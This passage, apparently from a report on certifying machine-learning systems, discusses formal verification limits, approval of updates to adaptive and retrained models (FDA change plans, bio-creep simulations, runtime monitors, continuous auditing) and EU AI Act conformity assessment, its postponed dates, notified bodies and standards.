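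Proofs also have limits. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. If NP and coNP are different, as most computer scientists believe, some networks have true properties whose shortest proofs are impractically long. Such cases may be rare in practice. A more immediate difficulty is that proof assistants, the programs that check mathematical proofs line by line, were not built for objects as large as these networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the program.

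Proofs that are easy to produce could help most with the ordinary code around a network. A programmer could add a rule that blocks the advice "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft is closer than a set distance. A proof that the rule works would cover only a few lines of code and hold whatever the network recommends. But the rule depends on a reliable measurement of the distance, and in a system with only a camera, that measurement may come from another network.

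### What an assessor can accept

International standards treat formal methods as an addition to testing. ISO/IEC (2025) drafted technical specification 42119-3 on analysing AI systems with formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and wrote in the introduction that these methods "complement testing". The draft cannot yet be used for certification, because ISO/IEC sent it back to committee in October 2025 and had not published it by April 2026. According to the draft, formal methods are recommended for certain safety-critical systems in ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers their use in assessing the robustness of neural networks, and in older standards for industrial electronics, railways and cars.

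The draft calls for developers to write a formal specification, build a mathematical model of the system, check the model against the specification with a verification tool, and keep monitoring the system in use. It also distinguishes sound verifiers, which never report that a property holds when it does not, from complete ones, which confirm every property that does hold. The interval method is sound but incomplete, as the two-neuron example showed. Soundness matters more for a certificate, because a sound but incomplete verifier may reject a good product but will not approve a bad one.

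The draft's chapter on formal methods does not set a radius that a network must withstand or a share of inputs that must pass. An assessor can therefore accept a proof as evidence only for the property it proves, and has to get the pass mark from a risk analysis. For the network with 66.0% certified accuracy, that property would be roughly that no change of up to 2 steps per pixel value alters the network's correct label for any of 6,604 listed photographs. The certificate should name the verifier, its version and the arithmetic that the proof assumes, as well as the parameters and the hardware.

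If a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, the draft suggests strengthening the precondition, which means shrinking the region of inputs, and trying again. This is legitimate in research, but a developer who repeats it often enough can end up with a valid proof about very few inputs. Before accepting a proof, the assessor should compare the region it covers with the conditions in which people will use the product.

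## Can a system that changes after approval stay certified?

A laboratory's verdict on the fruit recogniser, whether based on tests or proofs, applies only to one set of parameters. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the verdict describes a version that shops no longer use. The old results may still be a good guide to the new version, but someone has to show that they are. Aviation researchers faced this problem long before chatbot certification was considered, while working on software meant to keep damaged aircraft flying.

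### Controllers that learn in flight

An autopilot measures errors, such as a wing that is ten degrees too low, and moves the control surfaces to correct them. Numbers called gains determine how strongly it reacts. Engineers normally choose the gains before flight. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting them in the air, so it could, for example, learn to fly an aircraft with a jammed rudder.

Jacklin's 2008 NASA paper, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that after five decades of research the FAA had not certified any adaptive controller for civilian airspace. Aircraft in service instead used gain scheduling, in which engineers work out a set of gains for each flight condition, such as a given speed and altitude, and the computer selects the right set. Each set is a fixed controller that engineers can test. Gain scheduling doesn't work for damage,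 because nobody can list every way an aircraft might break.

Jacklin went through 25 topics in DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aircraft software standard, and found six that are harder for adaptive software: the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the overall certification plan and the development records. The main gap was that nobody had a reliable way to verify that a controller learns the right thing quickly enough.

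Simulation can cover too few cases, since trying every combination of ten quantities with five possible values each takes about 9.8 million runs. Engineers can also try to prove stability by Lyapunov's method, looking for an energy-like quantity that is positive whenever the aircraft is disturbed and never increases. Such a proof shows that the learning eventually becomes stable but not how soon, and the aircraft may crash before then. The proof also relies on equations for the aircraft, which damage can change.

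Faster learning isn't a simple fix either, because it can make the controller oscillate. When the controller is flying well, its errors are so small that it may start learning from sensor noise. Engineers can switch learning off while the errors are small, or add small disturbances so that the controller always has a real signal to learn from, though this makes control less precise.

As a standard safety measure, aircraft makers like to have two differently written programs do the same job, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two adaptive controllers may reach the same result by different routes, in which case differences along the way don't show that either is faulty.

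A study by Rockwell Collins and SIFT traces the conflict between civil aviation certification and systems that change after approval to certification's assumption that engineers completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Newer rules for machine learning have mostly kept that assumption, since EASA's guidance and the draft joint standard both exclude models that keep learning while in use.

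### Why not test again after every change?

For some products, testing each new version is practical. If the fruit recogniser's manufacturer retrains it weekly and the limit is one error in 1,000, the laboratory needs 52 sets of 2,995 photographs a year, or about 156,000. At ten seconds each, labelling them takes 433 hours. A maker of medical software may wait years for that many patients with a confirmed diagnosis. A model that learns from every customer will have changed before the laboratory finishes its first series of tests.

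Reusing the old test set would save work, but the developer learns something about the answers from every score. For example, suppose a developer who knows nothing about the task submits 1,000 sets of random guesses on 1,000 yes-or-no test cases, and sees only the score for each set, never the correct answers. About half of the sets score above 50% by luck. If the developer keeps those and takes their majority answer on each case, the combined guesses are right on about 71% of the test cases, but only 50% of new ones.

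Honest developers do something similar when they keep the changes that raise the score and drop the rest. Researchers have developed methods to limit this in machine-learning competitions, where many entries are scored on the same test data. But those methods don't work for an update that uses new kinds of measurement. If the next recogniser adds an infrared camera, the old photographs are useless for testing it.

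### Small losses that add up

Using new test data for every version prevents this leakage, but quality can still decline over a series of changes that each pass the test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last, the tenth may be much worse than the first. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software.

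Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. In the simulations, an update counted as acceptable if it lost no more than five percentage points on either measure and gained on at least one. In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update is acceptable, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

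Feng and colleagues compared six rules for approving updates. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity, so the table gives only sensitivity. The counts include the first version.

| Approval rule | Steady decline: versions approved | Final sensitivity | Ups and downs: versions approved | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1 | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | all | no better than guessing | 99 | 71.1% |
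| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with all approved versions, fixed error budget | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, budget that grows after proven improvements | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed bio-creep, and sensitivity fell by about seven points. Comparing only with the first version prevented most of that decline but failed in the other simulation. Once the software had improved, almost any later proposal still outperformed the original, so the rule approved updates that reversed the gains. The two rules that required comparison with every earlier approved version did well in both simulations.

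The error budget guards against developers who keep submitting updates until a bad one passes by luck. The fixed budget keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps at or below 0.2, so each test uses part of the budget until that test leaves the window.

Cautious approval rules can delay improvements. In a third simulation, the developer retrained the model on a growing body of data. Sensitivity ended at about 95% under every rule that allowed updates, but over the whole period it averaged 92% when the developer could release every update immediately and 82.5% under the fixed budget.

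The careful rules also failed when the patients changed so that different versions were better at different times. With the fixed budget, sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for the first version left alone, because bad updates looked good when tested. Feng and colleagues say their rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

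### Freezing the model

The simplest remedy is to forbid changes, and before 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms. A locked model's test results remain valid as long as the conditions of use stay the same, but its faults remain too. In the simulation with growing data, the version without updates stayed at a sensitivity of 57%.

Freezing doesn't have to mean one version for ever. A manufacturer can release a series of frozen versions, and a laboratory can carry over some of the evidence from one to the next. If the new version is wrong about an input, then either the old version was wrong too or the two versions disagree. So

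error rate of new version ≤ error rate of old version + rate of disagreement

The laboratory can use unlabelled photographs to measure how often the old and new versions of the model disagree. If they agree on 2,995 random photographs, it can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000. This test suits small changes, such as moving the model to a new chip. It helps little after full retraining, because changing only the random seed made D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers disagree on 16% of ordinary images.

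When comparing two versions of a system, the laboratory can save work by labelling only the photographs on which they disagree, because only those affect the difference between the two error rates. Suppose the versions disagree on 40 of 10,000 photographs. People label those 40 and find that the new version is right on 25, the old one on 10, and neither on 5. The error rate has fallen by 15 in 10,000, or 0.15 percentage points.

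### Approving the changes in advance

A regulator can also approve a plan for future updates together with the product. The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit powers to do this for medical devices in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain, and the FDA's August 2025 version, which is the current one, recommends the same three parts:

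- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria for acceptance set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application, even those that would otherwise need one. A plan can cover both manual updates and automatic ones, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Any other significant change still needs a new application.

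A plan for the fruit recogniser might allow retraining every three months on photographs from the same chain of shops. It would state how many new photographs each version must be tested on, how many errors it may make, and when the shops must go back to the previous version. The regulator approves a procedure for making and testing models that don't exist yet, so the quality of later versions depends heavily on how strict the acceptance test is.

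*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, from CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software reverts to version 1. The plan required version 2's sensitivity and specificity each to be no more than ten percentage points below version 1's.

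On 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The evidence that version 2 is better is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that it isn't much worse, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity begins at a loss of only 1.2 points.

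A ten-point margin is generous, though. If version 3 only has to come within ten points of version 2, and version 4 within ten points of version 3, the plan permits the kind of creep that Feng and colleagues simulated. The 300 patients were also those in the study that supported the original approval. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, acknowledge that this is not an independent validation. Using the set twice does little harm, but using it for every future version would do more.

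American law already limits one way that standards could slip from one device to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device had a change plan, the new one must be substantially equivalent to the version from before any changes under that plan, so a manufacturer can't justify a worse device by comparing it with a competitor's device that has gradually declined.

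Of 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of those 28 were in radiology. But the idea is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt such plans. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards.

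### Putting a simple guard around a learning component

Jacklin saw only two ways to certify an adaptive controller that nobody can show to be reliable in all conditions. Engineers could require less of it, which would make its tests more specific, or they could monitor it in flight. The most useful kind of monitor is a simple program that checks the learning component and takes over when necessary. If engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback, the safety claim still holds after every update to the learning component.

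Suppose a delivery robot learns its own routes and keeps adjusting them. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs one metre to stop. A monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, and the robot can travel 0.2 metres between measurements. If the monitor brakes whenever an obstacle is within 1.2 metres, the robot will not hit a stationary obstacle, whatever it has learned. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the limit should be 1.3 metres.

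This argument works because the danger depends on a distance that a sensor can measure, stopping is safe, and the robot has time to stop. It doesn't show that the robot will deliver parcels. A monitor for the fruit recogniser could reject labels for fruit that the shop doesn't stock, but detecting a pear labelled as an apple would take a second recogniser.

Some monitors are more complex, such as NASA's Confidence Tool, which Jacklin describes. It uses a statistical model to estimate how reliable a neural network's output is while the network is still learning. This can give a useful warning, but the statistical model also needs validation. A false alarm could also make a monitor disconnect a good controller on an ordinary flight. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, stresses that software for rare emergencies must not introduce malfunctions of its own.

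This remedy is also hard to apply to the damaged aircraft. The natural fallback is a conventional controller, but engineers want an adaptive one because a conventional controller may be unable to fly the damaged aircraft. The pilot can sometimes serve as the safeguard instead. Jacklin gives the example of an autopilot with a button that levels the wings. The authorities certified it as a tool for the pilot, not as an automatic adaptive controller.

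### Auditing all the time

Auditors traditionally visit every six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, and a fast-changing system can go wrong long before the next visit. The German research institute proposes continuous assessment instead. The developer first identifies the risks, sets measurable quality requirements and installs monitoring tools. From then on, software collects evidence about the datasets and the model's parameters, performance and robustness. An outside auditor receives this evidence in a standard format and assesses it, and an authority uses the auditor's reports to issue or withdraw the certificate.

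How quickly such a scheme detects a problem depends on how quickly it gets correct answers. Suppose an update raises the recogniser's error rate from its normal 1% to 3%. Auditors label 50 random photographs a day and raise the alarm if they find at least eight errors in 400. Over eight days, they have a 91% chance of detecting the change, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If they applied this test every day to the latest 400 photographs, they would detect problems sooner but raise more false alarms.

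A program can detect some early signs of distribution shift without labels. For example, it can detect within hours that many more photographs have yellow light than before, although this change alone doesn't show whether the recogniser is making more mistakes. A lender's customers may take years to repay or default, so auditors of its system may have nothing better than such early signs.

Fraunhofer FOKUS describes how the scheme works but does not report how many faulty updates it has caught. The scheme is designed to detect a bad update after release, and customers are exposed to the errors in the meantime. It therefore suits products whose errors somebody can correct afterwards.

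### Approval in stages

A regulator can also loosen its supervision in stages. Suppose it lets a company's AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm the AI can do. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. The physician then reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample from then on.

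The zero-failure formula shows what each stage can establish, with 95% confidence:

| Patients without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 500 | about 0.6% |

An AI that makes a mistake with one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of making none in its first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of making none in its first 500. So 100 good results are a reasonable basis for moving from approval in advance to review afterwards, as long as a physician can still correct a mistake in time, but a poor basis for ending supervision. Even 500 good results are evidence only about mistakes that the physician recognises, and about patients similar to those 500.

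These figures also depend on the AI staying the same. If the company released a new version after patient 300, only 200 of the first 500 patients would have tested it, and the limit for the new version would be about 1.5%. If the company released it after patient 500, only the weekly sample would test it. At 20 prescriptions a week, it would take 25 weeks to collect as much evidence as there was for the old version. A staged approval should therefore specify which updates send the product back to an earlier stage.

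### When is an updated system a new one?

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if the provider changes only a copy that a customer already uses. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

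Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt from counting as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception resembles the American change plan. A manufacturer that replaces one frozen model with another every three months isn't selling a system that continues to learn, but it can cite the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23).

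Unplanned changes are harder to judge. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes software that sorts a hospital's emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease brings in many older patients, who differ from the patients in the software's development data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds constraints to make the software fairer to different age groups, and a function that explains each decision by describing what would have changed it. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee.

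The software's accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. But clinicians notice the explanations for different patients have become so alike that they are useless in conversations with families, and many want a full reassessment. The provider has sold the software to twelve institutions, so the decision matters beyond one hospital.

Ferrario argues that an AI system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that make it trustworthy, and its overall level of trustworthiness. The new constraints and explanations change the requirements, and the retraining probably reflects a drop in trustworthiness. He concludes that the original system no longer exists, unless its documentation provided for these changes and its measure of trustworthiness can accommodate the drop.

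Ferrario's test is clearer than the Act's, but it is too strict in one respect. It combines accuracy, fairness and good explanations into one level, and a system whose level changes counts as a new system. Taken literally, the test would apply even to an update that only made the software more accurate. The Act is more lenient, since an improvement need not affect compliance. Different assessors could also weight the three qualities in Ferrario's test differently.

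Because sorting patients is still the intended purpose, the Act's test comes down to whether the changes affected compliance. To find out, somebody has to test the new version and check its explanations, which is a large part of the reassessment the provider hoped to avoid. A recital of the Act, which Ferrario quotes, sets a lower threshold. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. By that standard, the hospital's software almost certainly needs a new assessment. A month of overnight retraining also produces about 30 versions, and a provider who compared each one only with the previous night's could truthfully report 30 small changes, even if they added up to a large one.

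AI agents can change without anyone updating them. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can build up a memory and adjust its behaviour to the results of its actions while its parameters stay fixed. A checksum of the parameters would not detect these changes. As of April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the requirements of the EU AI Act if its provider cannot trace how its behaviour drifts. A provider could at least save the agent's memory with its parameters, so that an assessor can test the two together.

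### Which remedy suits which change

| Kind of change | Suitable remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An update that alters few outputs | Frozen versions, with a comparison of old and new | Random inputs from actual use, and labels for the disagreements |
| Regular retraining for the same purpose | A change plan | New test cases, and comparison with all earlier approved versions |
| Learning during use | A verified monitor | A danger that a reliable sensor can measure, a safe fallback and enough time |
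| New conditions of use while the model stays the same | Continuous auditing | Correct answers soon after each decision |
| A new purpose | A new assessment | Tests for the new application domain |

A manufacturer can often turn learning during use into regular retraining. The fruit recogniser could learn from every customer in the background while the scales keep using last month's version. Once a month, a laboratory would test a copy of the latest parameters on new photographs, and the shops would switch to it only if it passed. Customers would wait a few weeks for each improvement, but the delay is worth accepting to have a tested product.

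An adaptive flight controller can't wait a month, because the damage it has to learn about happened seconds ago. Engineers can test its learning method on many simulated kinds of damage and estimate how often it recovers the aircraft. This test treats the method as a fixed product and the damaged aircraft as its input. The estimate applies only to damage that resembles the simulated kinds, and nobody has a representative sample of the ways aircraft will break.

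## What do the law and assessors require today?

In the EU, the duty to assess a learning system depends mainly on its use, and hardly at all on whether it is frozen, random or adaptive. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and that product needs a third-party assessment under one of the EU laws in Annex I.

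The fruit recogniser meets neither condition. Annex I does not include the directive on scales, and Annex III has no entry for fruit. Under the 2026 amendments, a system used only for convenience or service efficiency does not count as a safety component either. The error limits in the scales directive apply to the displayed weight, not to the name of the fruit. Neither law requires a manufacturer to show anyone a test result for the recogniser before selling it.

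### Which systems take which route

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
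| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector's own rules prescribe; the AI Act has no procedure for them | Depends on the sector |

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the first two routes. A provider can apply common specifications instead of harmonised standards. These are technical rules that the Commission may adopt. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the Act exempts Annex III systems from assessment if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task.

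The provider's own assessment is called internal control, and VDE, the German electrical engineering association, confirms that it involves no notified body. Under Annex VI of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system does too. It also checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

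Nobody outside the company has to test CV-sorting software before it starts rejecting applicants, but the company itself does. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, which comes close to the minimum performance requirements that Nessler and colleagues ask for. But the company chooses the metric, the threshold and the sample. One company could accept wrongly rejecting one in five suitable applicants and another only one in fifty, and both could complete the procedure if each could defend its threshold as appropriate.

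The Commission can later require assessment by a notified body for these uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

For AI in products, the AI Act uses the procedures of the product laws. Most of these come from a common EU set of eight modules, A to H. Type examination, the procedure for shop scales, is module B. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the Act's own procedure for notified bodies largely mirrors module H1, in which the assessor approves the manufacturer's quality system and examines the design. The EU therefore modelled its procedure for biometric AI on the part of product law that relies least on testing a specimen.

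They also criticise how borrowing affects which systems are assessed. Whether an AI component counts as high-risk depends on whether the product around it needs a third-party assessment, and legislators decided which products need one with conventional hazards in mind. A product law can put a device in a low-risk class because it has little energy and no sharp edges, and its learned component then stays in that class however unpredictable the component is.

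### What a notified body may do

A provider that goes to a notified body submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the AI system's documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes the steps that follow, and their order matters to the dispute about testing.

The notified body first reads the documentation, with access to the datasets where relevant. It may then ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

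By default, then, a notified body reviews tests that somebody else ran. It could still follow Nessler and colleagues quite closely by collecting new photographs itself and relying only on tests whose samples it drew. Another notified body could accept the provider's test set after reading how the provider compiled it. Annex VII permits both approaches and sets no sample size, confidence level or failure rate that would distinguish the two.

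Assessors get access to the parameters late, which limits the methods they can use. Repeated runs, random sampling and the noise-based robustness certificate need only the system's outputs. Most formal proofs need the parameters, so an assessor would have to exhaust the alternatives first or let the provider run the verifier. Checking the model's identity is easier, because the conformity certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system, which could include a checksum.

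The Act's rule on training data clearly fits the view that assessors should examine more than behaviour. Even if a system passes every test, the notified body must refuse the certificate if the training data do not meet the requirements. The provider must then retrain the system before applying again. Nessler and colleagues, who reject rules about training data, would consider this a mistake.

After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically, can enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run additional tests on the certified systems. It also decides whether a planned change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

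A provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This stops the provider from submitting one system to several assessors and keeping the most favourable verdict. But the listed contents of an application do not include how many earlier versions failed, which an assessor needs to know to interpret a pass. Submitting a retrained model also arguably counts as a new application.

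### The postponed dates

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this was because standards and the national authorities were late.

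According to the EU's official text, the European Parliament adopted its position on this regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which cannot be right because it is earlier than both the Parliament's position and the Council's decision.

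A transitional rule will keep some systems out of assessment for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without additional certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that sells its first copy of a CV-sorting program on 1 December 2027 could therefore sell thousands more in 2029. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

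This gives providers a reason to leave a model unchanged, even when it has faults. A provider that discovers a bias in its software may hesitate to fix it if the fix would trigger a full assessment. Neither the article nor its recital settles whether retraining the same network on new data is a significant change of design, so it is unclear how many existing systems will ever be assessed.

The amendments moved machinery to the group of products whose own laws apply, so the cutting machine with a person detector no longer needs an assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on any that exist for the AI Act.

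### One standard, and it is about management

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements an engineer can check. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, whatever their sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to meet the EU AI Act's requirement to have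 such a system.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy, robustness and data quality, are elsewhere in the Act, and the standards for them are still in development. A provider of biometric systems may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for those requirements, and EN 18286 is not such a standard. If the rules applied today and there were no common specifications, every biometric provider would need a notified body.

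Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The lack of technical standards therefore sends more systems to notified bodies, which must also assess them without such standards.

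### Accredited is not designated

It is also uncertain who those notified bodies will be. An accreditation body may first attest that a company is competent. A national authority must then designate the company and notify the Commission and the other EU states. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only bodies that have completed this second step may carry out assessments under the Act.

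Two companies have announced the first step, accreditation. The testing company DEKRA obtained accreditation for biometric AI systems from the Dutch Accreditation Council and calls itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act. The British standards and certification company BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council on 24 March 2026. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high-risk biometric systems under AI Act* reports DEKRA's claim to be the first "officially authorized" organisation, but accreditation alone does not authorise a company to issue certificates under the Act.

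Designation has been slow because many states were slow to decide who should do it. The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that the national authorities were clearly settled in only nine of the 27 states, partly settled in twelve and unclear in six.

The delay poses the greatest risk to medical devices. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. Team-NB later estimated that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for assessment bodies to be designated and to assess every affected device.

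The 2026 amendments allow bodies already designated under a product law to assess the AI requirements too, provided an authority has checked certain aspects of their competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital describes this as a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin, so it would help manufacturers who want a certificate early but not those who wait for the deadline.

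The amendments also introduce codes for what a notified body is competent to assess. One set covers the product or the biometric use, and another covers the technology. A body that wants to assess emotion recognition from video, for example, would need the code for emotion recognition and the one for machine learning on images and video. There are separate codes for systems that learn from their environment, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies, including agents. The codes are a sensible way to keep experts on one technology, such as tabular data, from certifying another, such as a chatbot, but they do not specify which tests to run.

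### Does a management certificate certify paperwork?

For now, the only requirements of the Act that an assessor can check against a harmonised standard are those for the provider's organisation. Kuch and Kirmes regard certificates for management systems as the only basis for trusting opaque models. TÜV AUSTRIA and Nessler and colleagues object that a procedure without valid tests creates trust in systems that may not deserve it. Both sides have a stake in this question, since Kuch and Kirmes work for an accreditation body and TÜV AUSTRIA sells audits.

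Critics can fairly object to Article 17. It requires a quality management system to include procedures for examining, testing and validating the AI system, and to state how often the provider carries them out, but it does not require any particular test. Suppose one company tests each new version of a model on 20 images and another uses 3,000, and both release a version only if it makes no mistakes. A version that fails on one image in 50 has a 67% chance of passing the first company's test and almost no chance of passing the second's. An auditor who checks only that each company has a written procedure and follows it would approve both companies.

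A good auditor would ask why the first company thought 20 images were enough. The answer depends on a tolerable failure rate and a statistical argument, both of which belong in the missing technical standards. Without those standards, the auditor and the company can disagree indefinitely.

Auditing the organisation is useful because it can cover what a laboratory cannot see, including how many versions failed before the one it received, whether the company tests its updates, and what the company does when customers complain. For a system that changes every night, these practices matter more than last year's test result. They also determine how long a fault stays in use. If two companies release equally bad updates and one withdraws them after a day and the other after a month, customers of the second face about thirty times as many errors.

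"Only trust anchor" still overstates the case, because a laboratory can measure an opaque model's failure rate by sampling if the application domain is clear. Kuch and Kirmes's claim is more plausible for general-purpose assistants, because nobody knows how to sample their domain. Even then, a management certificate is evidence about the company, and a buyer who treats it as evidence about the assistant will be misled.

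When a system goes to a notified body under the EU Act, that body assesses both the organisation and the documentation of that system. The critics' worry applies mainly to internal control, where a company can cite a recognised standard for its management but has no comparable one for its product.

### Trying out the catalogues

While the standards are missing, companies can use assessment catalogues that research institutes have published. The best known in Germany comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the developer analyses the risks, sets targets that are as measurable as possible, documents the measures taken, and argues that they are sufficient.

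*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes an attempt to apply the Fraunhofer catalogue to a publicly available AI system that no longer had an active development team. The catalogue gave the assessment a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. The greater obstacle was missing documentation, because nobody was left to explain design decisions or supply records, and an outsider cannot reconstruct those from the model. This is some evidence against relying on process alone, since an assessor could still have measured the system's error rate in the usual way. But the case is unusually hard, because a company that wants a certificate can normally answer questions.

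A self-assessment from 2026 went better. Researchers applied two of the catalogue's dimensions, reliability and fairness, to a system that recognises emotions in faces. The first version's data represented some demographic groups poorly, and its predictions were often uncertain. The researchers used the catalogue's questions to improve the system, and the new version was more accurate and treated the groups more evenly. They concluded that it met the criteria for both dimensions, but that a catalogue cannot replace harmonised standards.

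The trial shows that a catalogue can help developers find and fix problems. It is weak evidence about assessment, because the same people set the targets, improved the system and judged the result. To find out whether the catalogue leads to sound verdicts, several independent assessors would have to apply it to the same system, ideally one with faults the organisers already knew about.

Emotion recognition also shows how far self-assessment is from legal compliance. The EU bans it in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Elsewhere it is generally a high-risk biometric use, so until technical standards or common specifications exist, a provider would need a notified body to assess the system, even if the provider had already assessed it carefully.

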